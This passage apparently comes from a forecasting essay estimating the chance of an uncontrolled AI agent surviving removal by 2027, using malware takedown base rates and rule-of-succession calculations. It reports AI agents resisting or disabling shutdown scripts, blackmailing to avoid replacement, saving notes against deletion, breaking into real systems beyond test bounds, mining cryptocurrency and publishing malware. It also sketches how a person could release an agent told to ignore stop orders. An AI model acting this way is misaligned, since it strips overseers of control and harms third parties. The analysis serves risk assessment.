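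Estimates of catastrophe are even less useful here. In a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg and colleagues of 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects individual estimates as high as 99.99%. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10–20% and says that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

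### How much weight these numbers deserve

Manifold's forecasts on the questions closest to shutdown don't deserve very much trust. Manifold reports that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that average covers many questions, most of which attract more interest than these. The stakes are also tiny. The most successful trader in the malware market made 368 units of Manifold's play money, about a third of what the site gives every new user. A trader who noticed that the 82% was badly wrong would have had to leave play money invested until 2030 to profit from it.

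Small differences in wording make the numbers hard to combine. On Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, eight traders gave a 66% chance that somebody will shut an AI system down because it seeks power, but a Yes would mean that the shutdown had worked. Wording also mattered in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 10 June 2026. Its experts gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because both were already on the market.

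Panels have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted in April and May how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found a larger error. It asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Their median answer was after 2030, but the researchers then found that models had already done so.

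Ånestrand made the opposite error, forecasting AI ability about right but expecting its consequences in the world far too early. So it would be a mistake to move every date for an uncontrolled agent earlier just because a panel predicted benchmark results too late. Whether an agent can earn money and survive attempts to remove it depends on banks, cloud providers and police as well as on the model, and there is little sign that forecasters overestimate how long those obstacles will last.

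Hidden agents also distort forecasters' records. If a question wrongly resolves No because nobody detected the agent, a forecaster who said 2% scores better than one who said 30%, even though 30% was closer to the truth. This matters less for agents that have already survived attempts to remove them, because somebody must have noticed them, but the victims may not disclose it.

AI forecasting systems are now good enough to be worth consulting. They are mostly commercial models with added software that guides them through lengthy research. According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, one came third behind two humans in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions on topics like elections and wars. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer edition and a 95% chance of winning one before 2030. When Alexander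 asked for the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, the company FutureSearch's system read 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and estimated 7%. Its competitor Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

At that price a forecaster could put both the loose and the strict wording to several systems every month, or change one rule at a time to see which one changes the forecast. Human panels are too slow and expensive for that. But agreement between the systems is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters, since the systems may use the same few models and the same articles. Their record also consists mainly of forecasts of events that resolve within months and have many precedents. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is much less data on long-term or truly strange events, and that AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting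 AI. The two systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that they were probably not good at that kind of question. He may have been rationalising, as he partly admits, but the same doubt applies to their forecasts of a first agent that people cannot remove.

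## A starting rate from malware and from years without a case

Ånestrand's scenario was detailed and most of its steps were plausible, yet its 100,000 agents have not appeared. Adding detail makes a story more persuasive but not more likely, so forecasters usually start from a base rate, or how often similar events have happened, and adjust it for what is unusual about the case. The adjustment for AI agents may be large, but a forecaster who starts at 15% at least has to say what evidence justifies moving to 50%.

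No past event matches this one, so the forecaster also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. The class that fits best, AI agents that people tried and failed to shut down, has no confirmed members. Malicious software is a much larger class, but most of it never spread far enough for anyone to organise against it. A useful compromise is malware that reached thousands of computers before companies or governments joined forces to remove it. Those cases suggest how often software survives a serious removal effort, but not how often an AI agent will get far enough to prompt one. The only record that bears on that second question is nearly four years in which people have run agents without a confirmed case.

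### Malware that outlived its removal

Conficker was a worm, malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and soon controlled millions of Windows machines. Its owners sent orders through web addresses that changed every day. In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the bodies that register web addresses began claiming those addresses first. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) judges that effort very successful, despite a few errors.

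Conficker's owners lost control of the worm, but it kept spreading. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed logs from Conficker's sinkhole, a set of servers run by defenders that infected machines contact instead of the worm owners' servers. Across 62 countries, infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the effort against the worm began. Six years on, almost a million machines were still infected. After the peak, infections in the median country fell by 37% a year. At that rate, only about 11% disappear in 90 days, and a million infections would take roughly 30 years to fall to one.

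Conficker lasted partly because it was robust, but also because people had stopped caring about it and nobody tried very hard to clean the infected machines. Several countries had set up national centres to help people disinfect their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there. They suspect that some internet providers didn't spend money on contacting customers because they saw too little danger in a worm without an owner.

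Mozi is a clearer case of software surviving without anyone maintaining it. From September 2019 it infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, up to 1.5 million in total. It was a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected devices pass the program and its orders directly to one another, so there is no central server for police to seize. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced Mozi on the devices that received it. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with about 17,000 in an earlier count from 2022. Mozi persists by infecting new devices through the same security flaws, which many owners and manufacturers have never fixed.

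Other peer-to-peer networks did worse once their owners were gone. GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, according to the law firm Hunton's *DOJ Announces Multinational Efforts to Disrupt Gameover Zeus Botnet* (2014). Authorities in several countries moved against it at the end of May 2014. That July, the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014) that all or nearly all of the active machines were out of the criminals' control. Infections had fallen by only 31%, so most of the computers still had the malware but were no longer receiving commands.

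Kelihos ended in much the same way in April 2017. According to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malware, US authorities announced the botnet's takedown and the arrest of its suspected operator that month. Kelihos was then in its fifth generation, and *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*, from the security firm CrowdStrike, estimates that it had 50,000 to 75,000 machines.

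Sality lasted far longer. It had been running since 2003 and, according to a Europol figure in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), included up to one million machines at its peak. Just over 15,000 remained on 31 August 2026, when CrowdStrike and authorities in several countries cut them off from the operator. Having no central server had protected Sality for two decades. But CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the operator had no practical way to update the whole network, so its machines still communicated as they had 20 years earlier. Defenders eventually understood this fixed behaviour well enough to use it against the network.

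### Malware that people rebuilt

The Emotet botnet disappeared in 2021 and came back later that year because people rebuilt it. *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) reports that authorities in eight countries disrupted the botnet in January and took over at least 700 servers. In *Emotet Returns* (2021), the analyst Brad Duncan describes seeing some leftover emails in the following weeks and then nothing new until 15 November. The gang behind Emotet was rebuilding it with help from another gang, TrickBot, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

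Kimwolf and Aisuru, an older, related botnet, recovered much faster. Kimwolf mainly infects Android TV boxes, about 1.8 million of them according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*, and criminals use it to knock websites offline. The security team Unit 42 (2026) found that takedowns disrupted Kimwolf twice in December 2025 and that its developers responded with a version that was harder to disrupt. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the United States, Canada and Germany acted on 19 March 2026 against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices.

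Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) reports that Aisuru's attack commands dropped overnight from 686 a day to none after the seizure, and Bitsight saw no more for over three weeks. From mid-April the botnet averaged 521 commands a day, a third of its earlier average of 1,559. Canadian police arrested a man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity, but Bitsight still saw Kimwolf searching for new devices on 7 July, 110 days after the seizure.

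Two other long-lived networks don't belong in the count, because neither had faced a joint removal effort when researchers measured it. FritzFrog, a peer-to-peer botnet on internet servers, reappeared after a lull and grew tenfold within a month, though to only about 1,500 machines, according to the internet company Akamai. People were still improving it in early 2024, as Akamai's *Frog4Shell* describes. After its operators had lost control of it, PlugX, a worm that spreads on USB drives, was still contacting a sinkhole from 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses each day, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*.

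### What share lasted 90 days

| Network | Joint effort began | State 90 days later | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Early 2009 | Spreading | Software alone |
| GameOver Zeus | May 2014 | Infected machines idle | Nothing |
| Kelihos | April 2017 | Infected machines idle | Nothing |
| Emotet | January 2021 | Inactive | People revived it in November |
| Mozi | Late 2023 | Spreading | Software alone |
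| Aisuru and Kimwolf | March 2026 | Attacking at a reduced rate | People |
| Sality | August 2026 | Cut off from its operator | Perhaps software alone |

Three of the seven (43%) were clearly still working after 90 days. Only two, Conficker and Mozi (29%), were doing so without anyone directing them, which the question requires of an AI agent. Sality may be a third, since it spreads through infected files without its operator's help. Infected machines that only wait for orders don't count, because an agent that only waited would no longer be working towards anything.

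These shares are almost certainly too high, because the sample consists of famous cases. Researchers write papers about Conficker and Mozi because they survived. When a botnet dies at the first attempt, the police issue a press release and few people ever look at it again. A fairer sample would include such cases, and eight are easy to find:

- Bredolab, Rustock and Coreflood, which authorities hit in 2010 and 2011, in eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*;
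- JackSkid and Mossad, the two other targets of the March 2026 operation;
- SocksEscort, with more than 369,000 devices, in The Brussels Times' *Europol disrupts botnet funneling abuse material through home routers*;
- Glassworm, whose four command channels defenders struck at once in May 2026, in CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026);
- a network of at least 17 million devices that Dutch police took offline, in an announcement by the Dutch cyber security centre, the NCSC (2026).

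If all eight stayed down, the share still working after 90 days falls to 3 of 15 (20%), and the share working without human direction falls to 2 of 15 (13%). Some of the eight probably came back or left something spreading, so the true figures for all 15 may be higher. The cases are too few and too uneven to narrow the estimate for software surviving alone much beyond 13–29%.

The range describes survival against a joint operation, so it applies to the strict reading. On the loose reading, an agent only has to withstand the people it affects, and defenders have done much worse against malware by that standard. Sality survived for 23 years on machines whose owners would have wanted it gone, and GameOver Zeus lasted about three years before governments stepped in. We can't calculate a percentage from such cases, because malware that victims removed quickly never became known. But once a program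 is on many thousands of machines, victims acting separately seldom seem to eliminate it.

### Whether an agent is more like the malware or its owner

In a malware operation, the program spreads, while people rent new servers and change tactics when something stops working. Conficker and Mozi could not change tactics, and survived only because so many devices stayed vulnerable. An AI agent would do both jobs. If it did them well, the quick recovery of Aisuru and Kimwolf might be a better guide to its prospects than the slow decline of Conficker.

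An important difference is that Emotet's owners could rebuild it, because the police had seized their servers but had not caught them. An agent exists only on computers, so removing its last copy also removes whatever would have rebuilt it. Emotet was inactive on day 90, and an agent with no active copies by then could not have come back unless it had left a dormant copy somewhere that could restart.

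Human operators also have money and contacts. Investigators pursuing Emotet's operators and their later botnets found that one main suspect had earned at least €69 million by renting out infrastructure for ransomware, according to Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Malware can persist on less money. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's operator stole at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency with the malware's main money-making tool of the past eight years. This was apparently enough for one person with few expenses, because the malware ran on victims' computers.

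An agent would find that harder to imitate. Mozi fits on a home router, but a full copy of an agent needs GPUs, whose owners are more likely to notice an intruder. A copy without its own weights still depends on a model provider. An agent's ability to adapt suggests a rate above 13–29%, but its need for hardware suggests a lower one, and hardware probably matters more for agents as they are in late 2026. Each improvement in small open-weight models makes hardware less of an obstacle.

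### Nearly four years without a case

Something that has never happened can still happen, so a base rate of zero is no use. The traditional remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has occurred S times in N trials has a chance of (S + 1)/(N + 2) of occurring in the next one.

The rule gives inconsistent answers when there are no natural trials to count. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If one trial is a decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1 in 3. If one trial is a year, it is 10 in 21, or 48%. They solve this by dividing time ever more finely, which brings the answer to 50% whatever the unit. A slightly more general version of their formula is

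P = 1 − (T / (T + t))^k

- P is the chance that the event happens at least once in the period ahead.
- T is the number of years in which it could have happened but didn't.
- t is the number of years ahead.
- k expresses what the forecaster believed before looking at the record. It works like a number of imaginary past events added to the real ones.

The formula assumes that events arrive at random at a constant but unknown average rate of λ a year. If λ were known, the chance of no event in t years would be e^(−λt). Before looking at the record, the forecaster gives each possible λ a weight proportional to λ^(k−1). After T years without an event, the forecaster multiplies each weight by e^(−λT), which reduces the weights of high rates the most. Averaging e^(−λt) over the updated weights gives (T / (T + t))^k, the chance of no event in the next t years, and subtracting it from 1 gives P.

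With k = 1, which Sevilla and Erdil recommend, all rates start with equal weight, and P is t/(T + t), the share of the whole period still to come. With k = ½, a standard choice known as the Jeffreys prior, low rates start with more weight, so P is smaller. With k = 0, P would be zero for anything that has never happened.

The deadline is 390 days after 6 December 2026, so t is 1.07 years. If no effort to remove an agent is already under way, the 90-day rule leaves only 300 days for one to begin, and t should be 0.82. T could start in March 2023 with Auto-GPT, a free program that let people run OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal, or in February 2026, when a model first did well on a test of the whole replication process.

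| Start of the record | T in years | k | Chance with t = 1.07 | Chance with t = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3.69 | 1 | 22% | 18% |
| March 2023 | 3.69 | ½ | 12% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 0.83 | 1 | 56% | 50% |
| February 2026 | 0.83 | ½ | 34% | 29% |

All these figures assume that none of the incidents with AI agents in 2026 met the seven rules.

### Why the start date matters so much

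The start date changes the answer more than anything else in the table, because T is the only real evidence in the formula. A good argument against starting in March 2023 is that the agents of that year did so badly in Kinniment and colleagues' tests that they could hardly have survived a determined attempt to remove them. Years in which an event was practically impossible provide no evidence about how often it happens once it is possible.

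Starting in February 2026 avoids that problem but leaves a record of only ten months. With k = 1, the formula implies an average of 1.2 such events a year, almost all of it from the one imaginary event. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does particularly badly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. That warning applies here because an agent has to meet five demanding conditions at once. A LessWrong post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, makes the related criticism that the original rule overstates the chance of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50% chance in the first trial. The post recommends choosing a lower starting probability from similar past cases or common sense.

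The formula also gives the same probability for every event that has not yet happened. Consider an agent that survives its victims' efforts for 90 days, one that survives a joint operation by governments, and one that survives for ten years. None has appeared since March 2023, so each would get 22% if it needed only to begin by the deadline. Because the three differ in difficulty, 22% can't be right for all of them. It is most reasonable for the least demanding, so the formula should inform the loose reading and not the strict one.

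### If the rate is rising

Agents are becoming more capable and people are running more of them, so a constant rate is hard to believe. The formula can account for this by giving later years more weight. If the daily chance of a case doubles every year, the 3.69 years since Auto-GPT count as only 1.33 years of evidence at today's rate, and the next 300 days count as 1.11 years. The chance of a case in those 300 days then rises from 18% to 45% with k = 1, and from 10% to 26% with k = ½. If the daily chance doubled every 180 days, the two figures would be 69% and 44%.

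That big increase comes from an assumption nobody can check. Successful escapes may not rise in proportion to agents' abilities, because providers and police are also learning, and an agent that does nine-tenths of what survival requires still gets caught. Assuming faster growth makes the answer depend less on the past record and more on k. A result of 69% therefore comes mostly from the forecaster's initial assumption and only slightly from what agents have done.

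Once one agent escapes, its copies could lead to many more cases in quick succession, which would make the average rate meaningless. This doesn't affect the forecast much, because one case is enough to resolve the question.

### A starting range for each reading

For the loose reading, 10–20% is a sensible starting range, close to the 10–18% that the formula gives for a record beginning in March 2023 and a window of 300 days. Agents' rising ability is a reason to go higher and the imaginary event built into the formula is a reason to go lower, but both effects are hard to measure, and there is no good argument that they cancel out exactly. The 19–23% derived from the Manifold market, whose question doesn't require copies to withstand removal, is some reason not to start much above 20%. Good evidence about what agents can do should be able to shift this range substantially.

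For the strict reading, multiplying the 10–20% by the 13–29% from the malware cases gives roughly 1–6%. That assumes governments would always mount a joint operation in time. They won't always do so, so the starting figure should be lower.

The operation against Kimwolf gives an idea of how fast governments can move. It involved three G20 countries, including the United States, and major cloud companies, as the strict reading requires. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) names Amazon Web Services and Google among those that helped. The operation came about five months after criminals had created Kimwolf from Aisuru, whereas Sality's operator had more than two decades. If governments took as long over an AI agent as they did over Kimwolf, the agent would have to appear by early May 2027 for a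 Yes on the strict reading to be possible.

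## How an uncontrolled agent could get started

An uncontrolled agent could get started in two ways. A person could release one, on purpose or through carelessness, which requires only that person and a capable model. An agent doing ordinary work could also exceed its limits and keep going, which requires both bad behavior by the agent and a gap in its containment.

### Release by people

A person could start an uncontrolled agent deliberately, by telling it to earn money, rent servers, keep copies of itself running and ignore any later message to stop. Developers try to train models out of misalignment, which means acting in ways that their developers or users don't want. That training doesn't help when the agent is doing what its user asked. Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove its reluctance to follow such instructions.

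People began trying this almost as soon as they had the tools. In April 2023, weeks after Auto-GPT was released, an anonymous user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web and posted some tweets, but made no progress toward that goal. The agents on iLands, which have to earn enough to cover their own running costs, are a more recent example. Neither case was dangerous, but both suggest that some people will launch such agents out of curiosity or for a joke. At the prices given earlier, a hobbyist could afford to run a small model for 90 days.

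Criminals and governments have stronger motives. In June 2026 Google sued a Chinese network that it accused of using a Gemini agent to send Americans phishing texts, according to The Hacker News. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that state-backed groups in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now rely on language models to research and target victims. OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face warns that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

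Most criminals want money from their agents, so they have good reason to stay in contact with them. An agent that still gets orders from its owner doesn't count for this question. It would count only if the owner were arrested, lost access or deliberately cut contact so that police couldn't trace them. Governments might value an agent that needs no contact, since regular messages can reveal who sent them, but they would also worry about it spreading to their own networks. Criminal and state use therefore makes capable agents more common, but not necessarily uncontrolled. Hobbyists may be more likely to produce an agent that nobody directs, though they have less money and skill.

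An uncontrolled agent could get started through simple carelessness. Somebody might start an agent on a prepaid account and forget about it, or a company might lose track of copies it thinks it has retired, as Reid and colleagues warn. Most such agents would stop when the credit ran out. A careless start matters only if the agent can pay for its own computing, or if its task gives it a reason to find more computers.

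### Agents that left their bounds in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents did things nobody had asked for. Companies discovered most of these incidents during training or during cybersecurity tests, where developers remove some safeguards to see what a model can do.

| Incident | What set it off | Who noticed | How long it ran | Copied itself? | Outlasted an order to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
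| ROME, from an Alibaba-affiliated team | Training; nobody asked it to mine cryptocurrency | Firewall monitoring | Not published | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | Cybersecurity tests they were trying to pass | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days, from reaching the internet to the end of the tests | None reported | None reported after OpenAI ended the tests |
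| Claude models, four incidents from January | Tests with internet access left open by mistake | Anthropic, in later reviews | About 10–34 hours a run | No | Nobody noticed in time to give one |
| Gemini at three companies, May | The same kind of mistake | The testing firm, Irregular | Not published | None reported | Nobody gave one; Google says it stopped by itself |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | A search tool that returned irrelevant results | OpenAI's monitoring | About 2½ hours after a person saw the alert | None reported | The automatic stop failed; a manual one worked |

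The AI agent ROME diverted some of the GPUs assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside address. The website AI Productivity reports that existing firewall monitoring caught this activity. An uncontrolled agent would need money, so mining is more worrying than most misbehaviour, but nobody has reported that ROME used the proceeds to keep itself running.

The Hugging Face incident is by far the best documented. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI's agents broke in because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their tests. OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, when one agent in training received a task that required files it couldn't access. Agents started leaving each other notes on a shared internal service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI took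 the service offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed it, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to exchange notes and reach the internet.

The agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company ended the tests the next day. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but their models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still cut the agents off.

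Two details in OpenAI's report matter more for shutdown than the break-in itself. On 19 July, agents built on a different model regained administrator access using information stored by earlier agents that were no longer running. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found another version, which was on the company's own computers and wasn't hiding.

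Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three Claude incidents on 30 July, involving six runs and three models, after a review of 141,006 runs. Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs and four models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The count excludes a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The first review implies roughly one serious case in every 23,500 runs that might have had internet access. That rate is low, but companies carry out enormous numbers of runs.

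In the worst Claude incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. It first needed an email address, so it tried to raise money for a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free email service that worked. This is weak evidence that agents in 2026 could adapt to obstacles but struggled to get funds. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the library's security removed it, about an hour after it appeared. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

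Google confirmed the Gemini incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. In one test, a fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed the real company's password. In the other two cases, it found login details online. According to Origo's *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026), Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, and Google treats this as proof that its safeguards worked. That may be too generous, because one Claude model also stopped by itself but usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same incident.

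The Claude and Gemini cases should not count as independent evidence, because Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for AI developers, ran both sets of tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular describes the breaches at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as a single issue, so they don't show four separate failures of containment. They do show that models from several developers will attack real systems when a test is badly set up.

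### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. The model was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't.

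The run continued for about two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure left people unsure whether to stop the run. The agent had not interfered with the stop mechanism, and it obtained only a chatbot's answers. Still, a company with complete control of the computers took far longer to act than to notice. The training process already penalised this behaviour, but not enough to prevent it.

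OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm that it had closed the gap and tested its systems further. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The September pause shows that a developer will accept a costly delay over an incident that harmed nobody, though withdrawing a commercial model would be a harder decision.

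### Other incidents, and those nobody has reported

Another case is closer to an attempt to survive removal. In June, OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that they posted about preserving information in case somebody terminated individual agents. When the administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name that would put it last. The agents were trying to save their notes, which is easier than keeping a model running, but a replacement agent would need those notes, among other things.

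Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands. According to Tom's Hardware, that figure includes failed attempts, and some of the incidents come from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so it is a poor measure of danger. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more selective. It includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published model reports, three from an OpenAI post and two that companies provided anonymously. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe ones. An Australian case supports that warning, since OpenAI took 84 days to notify a government agency that OpenAI agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal.

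### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Whether these agents went rogue depends on the meaning of "rogue". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits the Hugging Face case if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. He doesn't claim that the model had developed its own malicious goals. Google denies that Gemini ran loose. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it.

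Anthropic later changed its mind about the Mythos 5 incident and now describes the model's behaviour as misaligned. It says the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Researchers edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let the model continue. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but took much the same actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also maintains that no Claude model pursued a goal beyond its assigned exercise or tried to avoid oversight.

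The disagreement matters less for this forecast than for deciding whom to blame, because the forecast question doesn't depend on motives. It does matter whether an agent would have carried on after its task was over, and none of the incidents is a clear example of that. An agent taking a test has no need to continue once it has the answer, but one with an open-ended task, such as keeping a business running, would have more reason to stay active and to find somewhere else to run.

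### Tests of resistance to shutdown

There is a long-standing argument that such agents would resist being switched off, because an agent can't finish its task once somebody has stopped it. Staying active therefore helps with almost any goal, whether or not the agent cares about survival. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces this argument to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and reviews the experiments that have tested it.

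In the best-known experiments, the research group Palisade gave models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time. Palisade repeated the tests in October 2025 with clearer instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance generally fell, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time.

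Other experiments put more pressure on the models. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it discover that a replacement was coming. In about 2% of tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement, and in about 5% it tried to disable its monitoring. Without the strong goal, it tried to disable monitoring in less than 1% of tests. Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company, and several tried to blackmail an executive to prevent their shutdown. Chin notes that recent Claude models almost never do this in the same test, although newer ones have shown other kinds of bad behaviour.

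Sceptics have two good objections. The first is that researchers contrived these settings, often by removing every harmless option, so the rates don't measure how agents behave in ordinary use. Apollo described its work as a test of o1's capabilities and made no claim about its normal behaviour. The second is that the instructions were ambiguous. A model ordered both to finish its work and to stop can't obey both orders, and the order to stop could reasonably be mistaken for a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants to take control of an agent.

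Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, designed their tests to meet both objections. They took recordings of agents doing ordinary programming tasks, inserted an order to stop at one of ten points in each, and recorded what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its real operator. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six kinds of order, for 63,000 tests in all.

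| Source of the tasks | Share of tests in which the agent didn't stop | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| SWE-chat (recorded work with real developers) | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

Ambiguity about whether the order to stop was genuine clearly explains many of the failures. In an earlier version without the signature check, Qwen failed to stop in 47.5% of Terminal-Bench tests, and Anthropic's Fable 5 in 23%. With the check, Fable 5's rate fell to zero. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the failures, because on SWE-chat about 61% of them came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine. Agents often wrote that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. When warned about its budget, Kimi K3 hurried to apply its fix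 before the money ran out.

These rates are much lower than Palisade's and probably a better guide to everyday use. They still come from recordings, and in two of the three sources the agent's commands had no effect. More importantly, Biyani and colleagues measured whether an agent obeys a request to stop. An operator who gets no response can close the program or turn off the machine, and nothing in these tests allowed an agent to prevent that. A refusal matters mainly when the operator doesn't notice it, and on the two benchmarks most of the agents that failed to stop simply carried on working.

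The same experiments suggest that agents people release deliberately could be hard to stop. Researchers planted false stop orders in files that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. Users need agents that ignore strangers, because otherwise anybody could interrupt their work. But if the person who released such an agent has disappeared, it would ignore anyone else who tried to stop it. Qwen is also open-weight and small enough to run cheaply.

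### How likely a start is if the ability exists

Suppose some model can copy itself, find computers and adapt well enough to have a real chance of surviving. A start means that an agent using this model is working outside any test environment with nobody directing it. This has to happen early enough for a removal effort to begin by 2 October 2027. Whether any model will be that capable is a separate question.

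If people have been able to download the model for at least three months, someone will almost certainly release an uncontrolled agent, deliberately or carelessly. Only one of the many thousands of people with the file would need to do so. The main doubt is whether that person would have a good enough harness, but several good ones are free. A probability of about 97% seems reasonable.

If only closed models have the ability, release is harder. The company can screen requests and close accounts, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three Claude incidents it studied in depth. But a company has to recognise a dangerous agent among many legitimate ones, and an agent that earns money honestly at first would look harmless. A figure around 70% allows for some success in screening, though it is little more than a guess.

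The formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the chance that an agent gets started on its own. Serious incidents go back to January 2026, and in the about 0.9 years since then, no known agent has established itself outside its owner's control. Over the 300 days available, the formula gives 28% with k = ½ and 48% with k = 1. The estimate should stay near the lower figure because companies have tightened their test environments since the summer and no known incident involved an agent trying to keep itself running elsewhere. More capable agents and unreported cases are reasons not to go below that figure, so 30% is a fair estimate.

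| Who has a capable model | A person releases an agent | An agent leaves on its own | At least one of these |
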